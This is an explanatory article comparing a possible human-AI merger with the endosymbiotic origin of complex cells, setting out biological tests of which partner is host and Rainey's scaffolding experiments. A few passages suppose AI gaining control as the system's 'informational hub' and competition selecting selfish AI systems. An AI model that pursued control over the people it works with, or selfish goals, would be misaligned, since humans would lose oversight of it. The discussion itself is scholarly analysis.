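# Whether humans would be host or organelle in a merged human-AI system

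## What are a host and an organelle, and why ask which one humans would be?

Some evolutionary biologists think that humans and artificial intelligence (AI) could merge into a single individual that evolves as one unit. They usually compare this to the origin of the complex cells that make up every animal, plant and fungus. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium came to live inside another microbe, its host. The bacterium's descendants became mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy and cannot live outside it. Mitochondria are organelles, or working parts of a cell. If humans and AI merged in a comparable way, humans could become organelles, necessary parts of a larger system that AI runs. They could also become the host, since people currently decide which AI systems to build and copy.

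### How two microbes became one cell

Bacteria and archaea, the two groups of microbes without a cell nucleus, have separate ancestries and build their membranes from different fats. Complex (eukaryotic) cells keep their DNA in a nucleus and also have internal membranes, a skeleton of protein filaments and, in nearly all cases, mitochondria. Biologists now generally agree that mitochondria descend from a bacterium in the group Alphaproteobacteria. The other partner in the merger was most likely an archaeon from the Asgard group, which includes the closest known archaeal relatives of complex cells.

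Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, used duplicated genes to work out the order of events. After a gene duplicates, the two copies mutate separately, and the differences between them give an estimate of when the duplication happened. Kay and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families and concluded that the partnership was probably under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and that 85% of the duplications in genes of archaeal origin had happened before it began. If these dates are right, the bacterium entered a cell that already had a skeleton, internal membranes and a nucleus. Other biologists hold that the bacterium came early and set off the other changes. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* (2026) treats the order as unresolved, though its estimates also favour a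 late arrival.

How the bacterium got inside the archaeon is also uncertain. Paul Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute in Plön, writes in the magazine *Max Planck Research* that the two began in a loose association, which probably went through a long period of conflict until the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the archaeon. From then on, the bacteria multiplied inside a dividing cell, and the two lines reproduced together.

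Their later histories were very unequal. In *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis*, Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of more than 4,000 groups of proteins that are widespread in complex cells. Asgard archaea accounted for half of the statistical weight overall, and for almost all of the machinery that copies DNA, reads it and makes proteins from it. The Alphaproteobacteria made few clear contributions, mainly to energy conversion and to the assembly of iron-sulphur clusters, small metal components that many enzymes need.

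Meanwhile, the bacterium's descendants lost nearly all their genes. Human mitochondria keep 37, according to *Mitochondrial DNA Replication and Disease*, and only 13 of those encode proteins. Yet a human mitochondrion uses about 1,500 different proteins, and *The role of the nucleus in the control of mitochondrial precursor proteins* reports that 99% are encoded by genes in the nucleus. The cell makes these proteins outside the mitochondrion and moves them in through channels in its membranes. Control over the organelle's division also passed to the nucleus, according to *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei*. A mitochondrion still has DNA and still divides, but it can't maintain that DNA or keep dividing for long without supplies from the rest of the cell.

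Complex cells have membranes of the bacterial type, which is odd if the host was an archaeon. Some models explain this by proposing two mergers. First a bacterium took in an Asgard archaeon, whose line became the nucleus, and later the ancestor of the mitochondrion arrived. Tobiasson and colleagues consider a single merger with an archaeal host a simpler explanation. But if one of the two-merger models is right, the cell's control centre descends from a microbe that once lived inside another, so the host in a merger does not always end up in control.

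### Hosts, symbionts and new individuals

A symbiont is an organism that lives in close, lasting association with another of a different kind. An endosymbiont lives inside the body or cells of its partner, which is called the host. Reef corals, for example, host single-celled algae that feed them by photosynthesis. Gruber (2019), in *What's in a name?*, points out that the algae survive alone more easily than the corals do, and that many corals pick up new algae each generation. The two depend heavily on each other but are still separate species.

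An endosymbiont that has become part of the cell is an organelle. (Cells also have organelles that never lived independently, but those have no bearing on a merger.) Biologists disagree about when an endosymbiont becomes an organelle. According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, most call it an organelle once it imports proteins encoded by genes in the host's nucleus. Gruber draws the line at the point where the partners can no longer split into new species separately, and he calls a partner the host only if it keeps its own life cycle and its own way of recombining genes.

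The joining is an evolutionary transition in individuality. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a change after which things that could once reproduce independently reproduce only within a larger individual. Before the merger, the archaeon and the bacterium each reproduced on their own. Afterwards they reproduced only as parts of the whole cell, and the number of descendants a cell left depended on how well the partners worked together. Whole cells had become a Darwinian population, a set of things that vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so that natural selection can act on them.

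The idea grew out of a broader one. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions", mostly defined by changes in how living things store and transmit information. The last was the rise of human societies with language. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, critics objected that this transition had not fused free-living things into a larger individual, and much of the field has since concentrated on transitions that did. Under this narrower definition, AI could change human life as thoroughly as language did and still not bring about a major transition, because people and machines could remain separate, with no host and no organelle.

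Biologists sort these transitions by who joins. In a fraternal transition the parts are kin, like the cells of an animal, which all descend from one fertilised egg. In an egalitarian transition the partners are unlike, as the archaeon and the bacterium were. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) explains that the two kinds pose different problems. Kin are already similar, so the problem is how they come to reproduce as a group. Unlike partners each reproduce in their own way, and unless something brings the two into step, one can multiply at the other's expense. A union of humans and AI would be egalitarian in this sense. The name is a little misleading, because the partners need not end up equal. In the complex cell, the standard example, the mitochondrion kept only 37 genes.

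### What stands for reproduction in an AI model

Bacteria divide by themselves. An AI model leaves copies and successors through a series of steps that people, for now, organise.

The kind of model behind a chatbot consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far the output falls short, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers commonly train several candidates with different data, sizes or settings and compare them on tests. They release one and rework or abandon the rest.

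Copying the chosen model is then trivial, because the weights are a file and can be copied exactly. To deploy the model, the company loads copies onto many computers and lets people or other programs use them. When something better or cheaper is ready, the company retires the old model by switching its copies off. Retirement differs from death in that the file may stay in storage, and anyone who has it can run the model again.

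Developers make a successor by training again, and may start from the old model's weights or from random numbers. Either way, they reuse code, data and methods that worked before, and sometimes train the new model on text the old one generated. The successor therefore resembles its predecessor, though there is no fixed rule of inheritance as there is in genetics. The term "AI reproduction" covers both copies and successors. Exact copying only increases the number of models, so variety comes from new training, and tests and the market then select among the results.

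Whether this is reproduction in the biologist's sense is debatable. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's large language models as infrastructures that persist and change through retraining "without independent reproduction". The word "independent" matters because the models do have successors, but people produce them. In his 2023 paper, he imagined a more modest arrangement in which parents have the contents of their own AI devices copied onto new devices for their children.

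### From Slonczewski's essay to the present dispute

In 2013, Joan Slonczewski, a microbiologist and science fiction writer, compared humans to mitochondria in *Mitochondrial Singularity*, a short essay on the blog Ultraphyte. The "singularity" is the supposed day when machine intelligence overtakes the human mind. Slonczewski proposed that it might already be under way and might look like humans slowly losing functions and "becoming the mitochondria of our machines".

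The argument rests on how mitochondria lose genes to the nucleus. Mitochondrial DNA picks up copying errors much faster than nuclear DNA does. Occasionally a duplicate of a mitochondrial gene lands in the nucleus, where it is safer. The original can then decay without harm because the nuclear copy does the same job, and over many generations the mitochondrion comes to depend on the nucleus for one function after another. Slonczewski saw the same pattern in human skills. Writing, printing and computers took over much of the work of memory, and most people can no longer remember a seven-digit number long enough to dial it. Each time a machine becomes able to do a task, people redefine the task as not really human. The essay raises the same worry about imagination, which draws on memory, and about empathy, since robot baby seals already keep hospital patients company.

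Slonczewski's essay mistakenly counts about 1,500 former mitochondrial genes in the human nucleus. That is roughly the number of proteins at work in human mitochondria, and many of their genes never belonged to the bacterium. The nucleus took over the mitochondrion's functions partly by receiving transferred genes and partly by supplying substitutes from elsewhere. Machines seem to take over human skills in both ways too. A pocket calculator is a substitute, since it does arithmetic by its own method. A language model that has learned from human writing is closer to a transfer.

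Slonczewski did not think the matter was settled, noting that people "still turn the machines on and off (well… sometimes)" and still program them. The essay ends with the question of what essential thing humans would keep contributing to the machines they live in.

Biologists took up the question a decade later. Rainey (2023) argued that humans and their AI devices could begin to evolve as one unit if children reliably inherited the AI that their parents had shaped. Carmel and colleagues, introducing the journal issue that included Rainey's paper, noted that Daniel McShea, in the issue's final paper, doubts that humans are undergoing any transition in individuality or soon will. Rainey and Hochberg (2025) then brought the idea to a wider scientific audience in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary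 of the paper (2025), humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the "informational hub". Rainey (2026) added the term autogenic transition for a merger between a lineage and something it made, as humans made AI.

The case for the other side came from a separate argument about whether evolution will make AI dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between developers already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection by people with foresight is more like domestication and need not produce selfish systems. *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026), by Müller, Steels and the same Szathmáry who drew up the 1995 list, distinguished "breeder"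 scenarios, in which humans set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without such control. Boudry thought the three had overstated how near the danger is, and their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) invoked the precautionary principle.

One of two claims in this literature about humans' place is that they would be the organelle. It starts from a pattern shared by past transitions, in which the parts lost autonomy to the whole. Rainey argues in the 2026 paper that once selection acts on humans and AI together, it does so regardless of where the parts came from, so having made AI would not protect humans. Control would go to whichever part is best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. That part could be AI, which would leave humans, like mitochondria, in "an essential but subordinate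 role".

The argument that humans would be the host starts from reproduction. People have children without help from AI, whereas a model has copies and successors only if people train, choose and deploy them. In the *Quillette* essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry writes, "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction". He compares AI to domestic animals, but the same reasoning applied to a cell would make humans the host, because they control AI's reproduction.

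## Which biological features decide which partner is the host?

The biologist Miroslav Oborník has suggested looking at the complex cell from the bacterium's side, in which case humans would be "very sophisticated motile incubators for bacteria". In reply, Gruber accepted that complex cells depend on their mitochondria, but he thought the two sides were unequal because only one kept its own life cycle through the merger.

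The two disagree more about the word "host" than about the facts, because the word usually covers several things at once. A host houses its partner. People also expect it to carry the pair's reproduction, control when the partner divides, and hold the genes and regulation for both. They often assume, too, that it could live alone or find another partner, that it supplies the energy, and that it started the association. Biologists can test each of these separately, and in many living pairs some are true of one partner and some of the other.

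### Housing the partner and carrying its reproduction

Housing is the simplest feature to check, because a microscope usually shows which partner lives inside the other. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism just over 0.1 mm long, holds about 700 green algae of the genus *Chlorella*. According to *Differences in infectivity between endosymbiotic Chlorella variabilis cultivated outside host Paramecium bursaria*, a membrane around each alga protects it from the host's digestion.

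Living inside another organism can be good or bad for either partner. Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, follow the biologists Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon in using "symbiosis" for any lasting interaction, from disease to mutual benefit. According to the textbook chapter *Endosymbiosis* (2022), the same pair can shift between disease and mutual benefit when its surroundings change.

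To find out whether two partners reproduce together, biologists check whether parents pass the symbiont to their offspring. They also compare the partners' family trees, which should branch at the same points if the partners have always reproduced together. Aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap, carry *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in their cells and makes amino acids that sap lacks. Aphid mothers pass *Buchnera* to their young, and the two have diversified together for millions of years. The bobtail squid, by contrast, picks up new light-producing bacteria in every generation, and both partners can live alone.

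A species can depend on another without the two reproducing together. The deep-sea tubeworm *Riftia* cannot live without its bacteria, yet each young worm has to take them up from the surrounding water. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them need each other to complete their life cycles, but they never reproduce as a unit.

Athreya and colleagues built a mathematical model to see whether dependence or joint reproduction evolves first. Each partner has two traits that start at zero and can rise to one. Dependence is how far it has given up growing alone, and joint reproduction is how tightly it ties its reproduction to the other's. In the early stages, dependence evolved faster, even though the model did not link the two traits. In some versions, the pair never became fully dependent or fully joined. The kind of human-AI union Rainey proposes would need both dependence and joint reproduction.

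In lichens, the partner that houses the other does not always pass it on when it reproduces. A lichen is a fungus that grows around algae or photosynthetic bacteria and lives on the sugar they make. The fungus forms most of the body, and biologists usually call it the host. Many lichen fungi release spores that contain no algae, so the young fungus has to find its own. Others shed small packets that hold both partners.

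When two partners always reproduce together, Gruber attributes the reproduction to the partner whose life cycle the pair follows. Mitochondria reach the next generation only when the cell divides and, in animals, mostly through the egg. *Buchnera* likewise follows the aphid's life cycle. Gruber still hesitates to call such insect symbionts organelles, because some insects have replaced an old symbiont with a new one.

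### Controlling when the partner divides

Researchers can test for control by changing the conditions, counting the symbionts, and comparing them with symbionts growing alone. Lowe, Minter and colleagues did this with *Paramecium bursaria* in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis* (2016). They grew the host and its algae separately and together, at a range of light levels starting from darkness, and gave the hosts either plenty of bacteria to eat or very few.

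Free-living algae became more numerous as the light grew stronger, but the number of algae per host cell peaked in dim light and was lowest in the brightest. The free algae thrived at that same brightness, so light damage can't explain the fall. Lowe and colleagues concluded that the host was holding the numbers down. In bright light each alga makes more sugar, so the host needs fewer algae and supplies them with less nitrogen. The algae inside the host also used light less efficiently than free ones, which suggests they were short of nitrogen.

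The host benefited from the algae only in good light. In bright light with little food, hosts with algae grew about five times as fast as hosts without. In the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they multiplied. The algae did not benefit from living inside the host at any light level. Some got out and lived freely in the water, but only in dim light, when the host gained nothing from keeping them.

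Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, list several ways the host might do this, including rationing nutrients, regulating the algae's division and eating them. *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis contributes to survival* reports that the host digests some of its algae all the time, even when it has light and other food. It digests more when it is hungry or in the dark.

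Asari and Kodama (2026), in *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria*, describe the relationship as mutualism rather than exploitation, because the algae give sugar and oxygen and receive nitrogen and carbon dioxide. Much of the disagreement is about whether to compare the algae's situation with living alone. Each side receives something, but the algae in the experiment would have done better alone. Lowe and colleagues allow that living inside the host might be worth more to the algae in a real pond, with predators and parasites, than in the laboratory. That would change who benefits, but the host would still control how many algae it carries.

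One partner can also control another without housing it. People decide which domestic animals and crop plants breed, and Gruber notes that these species have lost much of their reproductive independence, as organelles have. He doesn't count them as parts of humans, though. People can do without any particular one, many of them can live wild, and new species of wheat have arisen without any matching split among humans. Developers now also control the copying of AI models without housing the models in their bodies.

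### Holding the genes: the mitochondrion in detail

To learn which partner holds the genes, biologists sequence both genomes, then trace where the cell makes each protein and where that protein works. The mitochondrion is an extreme case, with only 37 genes left in humans. Nobody knows how many genes its ancestor had, but Slonczewski's essay on Ultraphyte puts the number at about 4,000, similar to the gut bacterium *E. coli*. If so, human mitochondria have kept less than 1% of the original set. Thirteen of the 37 genes encode proteins used in respiration, and the other 24 encode RNA molecules that the mitochondrion needs to make those proteins.

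A protein from a nuclear gene reaches the mitochondrion in several steps:

1. The nucleus copies the gene into messenger RNA, which leaves through a pore.
2. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, build the protein outside the mitochondrion. Many such proteins begin with a short stretch that works as an address label.
3. Receptors on the mitochondrion bind the label, and channels in its two membranes let the unfolded protein through.
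4. A molecular motor pulls the protein inside, and an enzyme cuts off the label.

Gruber reports a proposal by the biologist Eva Nowack in which the host's control over the symbiont comes before the symbiont's dependence and helps to bring it about. The host first sends its own proteins into the symbiont, perhaps to control it. The symbiont can lose genes without dying only after that, because the imported proteins already do the work of the lost genes. Nowack would call the symbiont an organelle once it needs the imports to survive and multiply.

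Aphids provide some support for this. The pea aphid sends its bacterial symbiont, *Buchnera*, a protein made from a gene in the aphid's own genome. The gene originally came from a different bacterium. So a host can supply proteins to a partner that still has a working genome and that most biologists still call a symbiont.

In the complex cell, the system that imports proteins into the mitochondrion is partly of bacterial origin. Kay and colleagues dated duplications in three gene families that came from the mitochondrion's ancestor and now help import or process proteins. The duplications all fall between about 2.3 and 2.0 billion years ago, close to their date for the merger. Other genes from the bacterium now work outside the mitochondrion, some of them in DNA repair, while some proteins of archaeal ancestry now work inside it. Most of the genes ended up in the nucleus, but their location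 doesn't show which partner they came from.

Control of division moved in a similar way. Free-living bacteria generally pinch themselves in two using a ring of protein built on the inside. In animal cells, a ring forms around the outside of the mitochondrion, and a nuclear gene encodes the protein that does the pinching. When the cell divides, it shares its mitochondria between its daughters. Mitochondria don't divide strictly in step with the cell, since they also divide in cells that have stopped dividing, such as nerve cells. The nucleus provides the equipment for mitochondrial division, along with signals that speed it up or slow it down.

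The few genes left in the mitochondrion still matter to the whole organism because their products have to be compatible with those of nuclear genes. Gruber notes that a mismatch lowers an organism's fitness and can even stop two populations from interbreeding.

### Living alone, supplying energy and starting the association

The direct test of dependence is to separate the partners. *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* (Sullivan, 2017) gives the working definition of an obligate endosymbiosis as one in which removing the symbiont kills both partners. The test is hard to carry out because a symbiont may die in the laboratory only because it lacks the right food. *Experimental uncoupling of hosts and endosymbionts* (Feng and Wilson, 2024) describes a success with *Fukatsuia*, another bacterium that aphids inherit. Researchers grew it alone in a simple medium and then returned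 it to aphids, where it settled and passed to the next generation.

The partner in control is sometimes the one that can't live alone. Sørensen and colleagues report that in some strains of *Paramecium bursaria* the host and its algae can each live alone, in others neither can, and in others only the algae can. Yet hosts from many regions show similar control over their algae.

An organism can also need a kind of partner without needing a particular one. *Euplotes*, another single-celled organism, dies without bacteria such as *Polynucleobacter*. *Hostage situation or harmony?*, a research summary from the University of British Columbia, reports that *Euplotes* keeps taking new bacteria from its surroundings and discarding the old ones. Patrick Keeling, the study's senior author, compared this to changing clothes. Although *Euplotes* depends completely on the bacteria, it is the one using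 them, because it can replace each one and they gain nothing from the arrangement. Biologists who tested only whether the host could survive alone would have concluded the opposite.

In the complex cell, neither the host nor the mitochondrion can leave. Gruber (2019) knew of only one complex organism that had lost its mitochondria altogether, the single-celled *Monocercomonoides*. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) explains how this mutual dependence can arise. Energy production moved from the cell's outer membrane to the mitochondrion, while genes moved from the mitochondrion to the nucleus, so each partner came to rely on the other for something essential. This could have happened even if neither benefited, and Lynch and colleagues doubt the common view that mitochondria gave the early complex cell a large energy boost.

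Energy supply is a poor sign of which partner is the host. *Chlorella* releases an estimated 57% of the carbon it fixes to *Paramecium*. The algae in reef corals give up about 95% of what they make, and Sørensen and colleagues report that these algae double in number every 70 to 100 days inside the coral, compared with every three days outside. Studies of lichens have found that the symbionts there also grow more slowly inside than alone. In these cases the housed partner supplies the energy, as it does in the complex cell. Supplying the energy for a union with AI would not make humans its host.

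Biologists have a harder time establishing which partner started the association, because the early stages are usually long gone. They can reconstruct family trees to infer how a symbiont's ancestors lived. Sørensen and colleagues cite one such reconstruction of 42 bacterial symbionts that now benefit their hosts. It traced 32 to parasites and nine to partners that were helpful from the start, with one unclear. The mitochondrion's ancestor may also have been a parasite, in which case the partner that began the association became the organelle.

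The host may instead capture its partner. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model in which a host catches members of a free-living species, and those still free spend resources on defending themselves. If defence uses enough resources, a captive can leave more offspring than a free individual living among captors. Natural selection then favours captives that stay and pass from a host to its offspring, and escape becomes difficult. The captured species benefits only in comparison with living free among captors, and would have done best with no captors at all.

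### Hosts under the influence of their symbionts

*Wolbachia* is a bacterium that lives in the cells of insects and some other animals. *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae* gives an estimate that it infects 25–70% of insects. The insect is the host in three respects: it houses the bacterium, feeds it, and passes it to the next generation, mainly through its eggs.

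Many strains of the bacterium *Wolbachia* affect which of their insect hosts' offspring survive. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many or all of the embryos die, but they live if the female carries the same strain. Infected females therefore leave more offspring than uninfected ones wherever infected males are common, and the bacterium spreads because females pass it on. This effect, called cytoplasmic incompatibility, allows a symbiont to become common even if it does the insect some harm.

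Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, think researchers often use the word "manipulation" too quickly, assuming that the host is harmed without showing it. A new strain also has to raise its host's fitness to start spreading, because infected males are rare at first and killing embryos gives it little advantage. Theory predicts that the embryo killing will weaken over time. These are good reasons to doubt that *Wolbachia* is generally bad for insects, but the bacterium still has some control, since it influences its host's reproduction from within.

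A symbiont can also make its host dependent on it. Sullivan describes bacteria that take over a basic process in the host, or become part of it, until the host needs them for something it once did alone. He calls such relationships addictive. In one laboratory case, bacteria that infected a culture of amoebae began as parasites and later evolved into beneficial partners. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* mentions infected cells that, after several years, could not live without their parasites. A removal test would show that these hosts depend on their bacteria, but not whether they ever benefited from them.

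Lynch and colleagues worked out when a symbiont that can't leave should evolve to help its host and when it should evolve to drain it. Selection acts at two levels. Inside a host cell, symbionts compete with one another, and those that take more from the host do better. Host cells also compete, and those with helpful symbionts do better. When the outcome depends on the symbionts' genes alone, helpful symbionts win if

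αN > β(K + 2Nm)

Here N is the number of host cells and K is the number of symbionts in each. When a symbiont becomes slightly more helpful, its host gains an advantage α, and the symbiont has a disadvantage β in competition with its neighbours. The chance that a host cell takes in a symbiont from outside in a given generation is m.

Suppose that α and β are equal and each host holds 1,000 symbionts. If symbionts pass only from parent to offspring, m is zero, and helpful symbionts prevail once there are more than 1,000 hosts. If every host takes in one outside symbiont per generation, m is one, and helpful symbionts don't prevail however many hosts there are. Strict inheritance favours the host because its symbionts' descendants can live only in the host's descendants. The host also evolves to get better at extracting resources from its symbionts. The two effects often cancel, leaving the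 host no better off than before.

In the model, symbionts cannot make the host serve them. All the symbionts competing in a cell share the same host, so help from the host gives none of them an advantage over the others. Lynch and colleagues find it hard to see how such a reversal could work, since selection among hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive. But their model contains no uninfected hosts, and *Wolbachia* spreads by reducing the number of offspring uninfected hosts have. The result is therefore a reason to expect hosts to keep the advantage in closed, inherited partnerships, but weaker evidence about symbionts that can act on hosts other than their own.

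### What became of the archaeal host

Neither the archaeon nor the bacterium survived as a separate being, so it would be too simple to say that the archaeon won. Today's Asgard archaea are cousins of the host. Gruber cites an older description of organelle formation as an "antisymbiotic process", because it ends the relationship between two species by making them one. After that, the term "host" describes ancestry and whose life cycle the cell follows.

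The nucleus is itself an organelle in the broad sense. It holds nearly all the DNA, but it can't live or divide by itself, and like the mitochondrion, it imports its proteins from the rest of the cell. If it began to form before the mitochondrion arrived, as Kay and colleagues think, it may at first have protected the DNA, kept the cell from making proteins from unfinished gene copies, or helped defend against viruses. Tobiasson and colleagues regard its origin as unresolved, partly because its envelope is continuous with internal membranes of the bacterial type. The nucleus that "controls" the mitochondrion is therefore a dependent part of the merged cell, not a surviving archaeon inside it.

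The genes in the nucleus are not all archaeal either. In about a third of the gene groups that Tobiasson and colleagues could place with confidence, the closest match was to neither Asgard archaea nor the mitochondrion's relatives. These genes seem to have come in small numbers from many other bacteria, before and after the merger. *The Asgard Archaeal-Unique Contribution to Protein Families of the Eukaryotic Common Ancestor* (Knopp, Stockhorst and colleagues, 2021) puts the archaeal contribution at only 0.3% of the protein families in the last common ancestor of complex cells. Tobiasson and colleagues found 50%, partly because the two studies counted different things. Knopp and colleagues counted families that complex cells share with Asgard archaea and no other microbes. Tobiasson and colleagues included families found in many microbes and looked for the closest relative of the version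 in complex cells. Their approach is better for tracing ancestry, though most of the Asgard genomes available to them were incomplete.

If the host was an archaeon, its descendants kept its machinery for copying DNA but replaced its type of membrane with the bacterial type. Kay and colleagues found that genes from bacteria drove the change, and some of these don't seem to have come from the mitochondrion's ancestor. At least one archaeal enzyme family was repurposed to make the new lipids. The switch probably passed through a stage with mixed membranes. Researchers have engineered living bacteria with such membranes, but this usually reduced their fitness substantially.

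### The features compared

Of the seven features, carrying the pair's reproduction comes closest to deciding which partner is the host. A lineage that can continue only through another's life cycle has lost its independence, however useful it is. The other partner keeps it in that position by controlling its division and holding the genes. A partner that depends on the other can still be the host if it can replace the other, as *Euplotes* can. "Host" literally means the partner that houses the other, but *Wolbachia* is an example of how housing guarantees little. Energy supply and origin are even weaker guides.

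| Feature | How biologists test it | Which side has it in the complex cell | A case where it comes apart from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses the other partner | Look under a microscope | The archaeon, unless a bacterium had taken it in first | Insects house *Wolbachia*, which alters their reproduction |
| Carries the pair's reproduction | Follow the symbiont to the offspring; compare family trees | The cell whose life cycle continued, with mitochondria inside | *Riftia* houses its bacteria, but each young worm takes up its own |
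| Controls when the other divides | Count symbionts under different conditions and compare them with free ones | The nucleus, through the proteins it encodes | People control the breeding of wheat without housing it |
| Holds the genes and regulation for both | Sequence the genomes; trace where proteins come from and where they work | The nucleus, which includes many bacterial genes | Aphids send a protein into *Buchnera*, which still has its own working genome |
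| Can live alone or replace its partner | Separate the partners and grow each alone; look for past replacements | Neither, with one known exception | *Euplotes* can't live without its bacteria but regularly replaces them |
| Supplies energy | Measure the sugar or other fuel that passes between them | The mitochondrion | Coral algae give up most of their sugar and grow far more slowly |
| Started the association | Reconstruct ancestors; watch new pairs evolve in the laboratory | Unknown | Amoebae became hosts to bacteria that had invaded them as parasites |

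## When would humans and AI count as one individual?

An organelle is part of a larger individual, so humans could be organelles in the strict sense, or the host in a merged cell, only if they and AI had become one individual. Biologists also use "host" more loosely, as when they call *Paramecium* the host of its algae although the two remain separate species. Humans and AI could have a similarly unequal relationship without merging.

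### The test for a composite

To count as an evolving individual, a composite of humans and AI must pass the test that biologists apply to any Darwinian population. There must be many composites, and they must differ. They must produce new composites that resemble their parents, and the differences must affect how many offspring each one leaves. Rainey gives honeybee colonies as an example. Colonies differ and produce new colonies, and each new colony resembles its parent because it descends from a single queen.

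A person and an AI assistant would pass the test as one unit only if children tended to get an assistant like their parents' because of who their parents are. It would not be enough for people with a certain kind of assistant to have more children than other people. If the children chose their own assistants from whatever was on the market, the useful combination would end with the parents. Selection might still favour people who work well with AI, but the AI would only be part of their surroundings, like the climate.

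McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, treats individuality as a matter of degree, which depends on how long and how strongly selection has acted on the whole. A starfish has far more of it than *Volvox*, a hollow ball of green algal cells with only two cell types. The first human-AI composites to count as individuals would have even less than *Volvox*, and it might take many generations of selection before one partner looked like a host and the other like an organelle.

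### How an outside rule can make a group evolve

The origin of any new kind of individual involves a circular problem. Groups must reproduce before natural selection can act on them, but reproduction is complicated, and complicated traits normally evolve by natural selection. Rainey's proposed solution is a scaffold, an outside condition that makes groups vary, reproduce and inherit traits before they can do so by themselves.

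His example from nature is a pond where bacteria use up most of the oxygen. Oxygen is plentiful at the surface, but a cell can stay there only by clinging to a reed. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat, which eventually grows too heavy and collapses. Cells from another mat then drift across and settle on the empty reed. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats separate, each collapse makes room for a new mat, and the new mat resembles the one its founder came from. Although the cells have no inborn ability to live as a group, a fast-growing cell whose mat soon collapses loses out to a slower-growing one whose mat lasts.

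Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell carried out a laboratory version for Rainey's 2023 paper. They used two types of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in colour: one glowed green and the other red. A community with equal numbers of each looked yellow. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers put an even mix of the two types into each of 60 wells on a plastic plate and let the bacteria grow for 48 hours.
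2. They measured the colour of each community, kept the 30 closest to an even mix and discarded the other 30.
3. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each community they had kept and put each sample in a fresh well, which brought the number back to 60.
4. They repeated this for 35 cycles, or about ten weeks.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure but chose the 30 survivors at random. Green cells took over every community because they grow faster than red ones. When the researchers selected for yellow, the communities stayed mixed.

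At first, the offspring communities resembled their parents only loosely. A sample of 100 cells from a community with equal numbers of green and yellow cells contains 50 green cells on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. About one sample in 20 will therefore have at least 60 cells of one colour by chance. The green cells then grow faster, which shifts every community towards green. The mix survived because the researchers kept removing the communities that had drifted furthest.

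The experiment shows that selection among groups can outweigh selection within them, even when the members have no history of cooperating. Rainey expects that the groups would eventually stop needing the scaffold. He imagines that only one offspring community in ten closely resembles its parent at first. Then a mutant red cell appears that interacts with green cells and raises the share to half. Communities with that mutant would soon replace the rest. In mathematical models, such interactions evolve, and communities still resemble their parents after the scaffold is gone. The bacteria in the 35-cycle experiment did not reach this stage, so it remains a prediction.

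Rainey uses the experiment and the models together as a guide to what would happen with humans and AI, but the experiment gives limited support for that. The bacteria could not leave their wells, and every two days the researchers destroyed half the communities, choosing which ones by a standard they had set. No authority does anything similar to households. Both types of bacteria could divide by themselves, whereas AI models have copies and successors only when people make them. An even mix was an advantage only because the researchers rewarded it, so the result is not evidence about whether people with AI would have more children than people without.

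Rainey doubts that a scaffold could turn groups of people into lasting individuals. He imagines a state that assigns everyone to a group, bans marriage and migration between groups, and splits successful groups in two to replace failed ones. The groups would evolve as long as the state enforced these rules. But their members would be genetically mixed and would often gain by breaking the rules, so he sees almost no chance that the groups would maintain the arrangement without the state.

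### Children who inherit their parents' AI

Rainey thinks a union with AI would be much easier to bring about, because software can be copied from one generation to the next. He imagines a law that requires everyone to have a personal AI device, which learns from its owner, and requires parents to copy the contents of their devices onto a new one for each child. Parents would then pass on their AI along with their genes, without anyone having to build it into eggs or sperm.

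Each person and device would then form a pair that differed from other pairs and produced new pairs like itself. If some pairs had more children than others because of how the person and the AI worked together, selection would act on the pairs. The devices would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects that selection would quickly make people fully dependent on the devices.

He suggests that copying from one parent would probably work better than copying from both. Mitochondria normally come from one parent, and if they came from two, the two sets could compete inside the child and harm it. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what parents pass to their children, for example by adding algorithms that steer people towards its goals.

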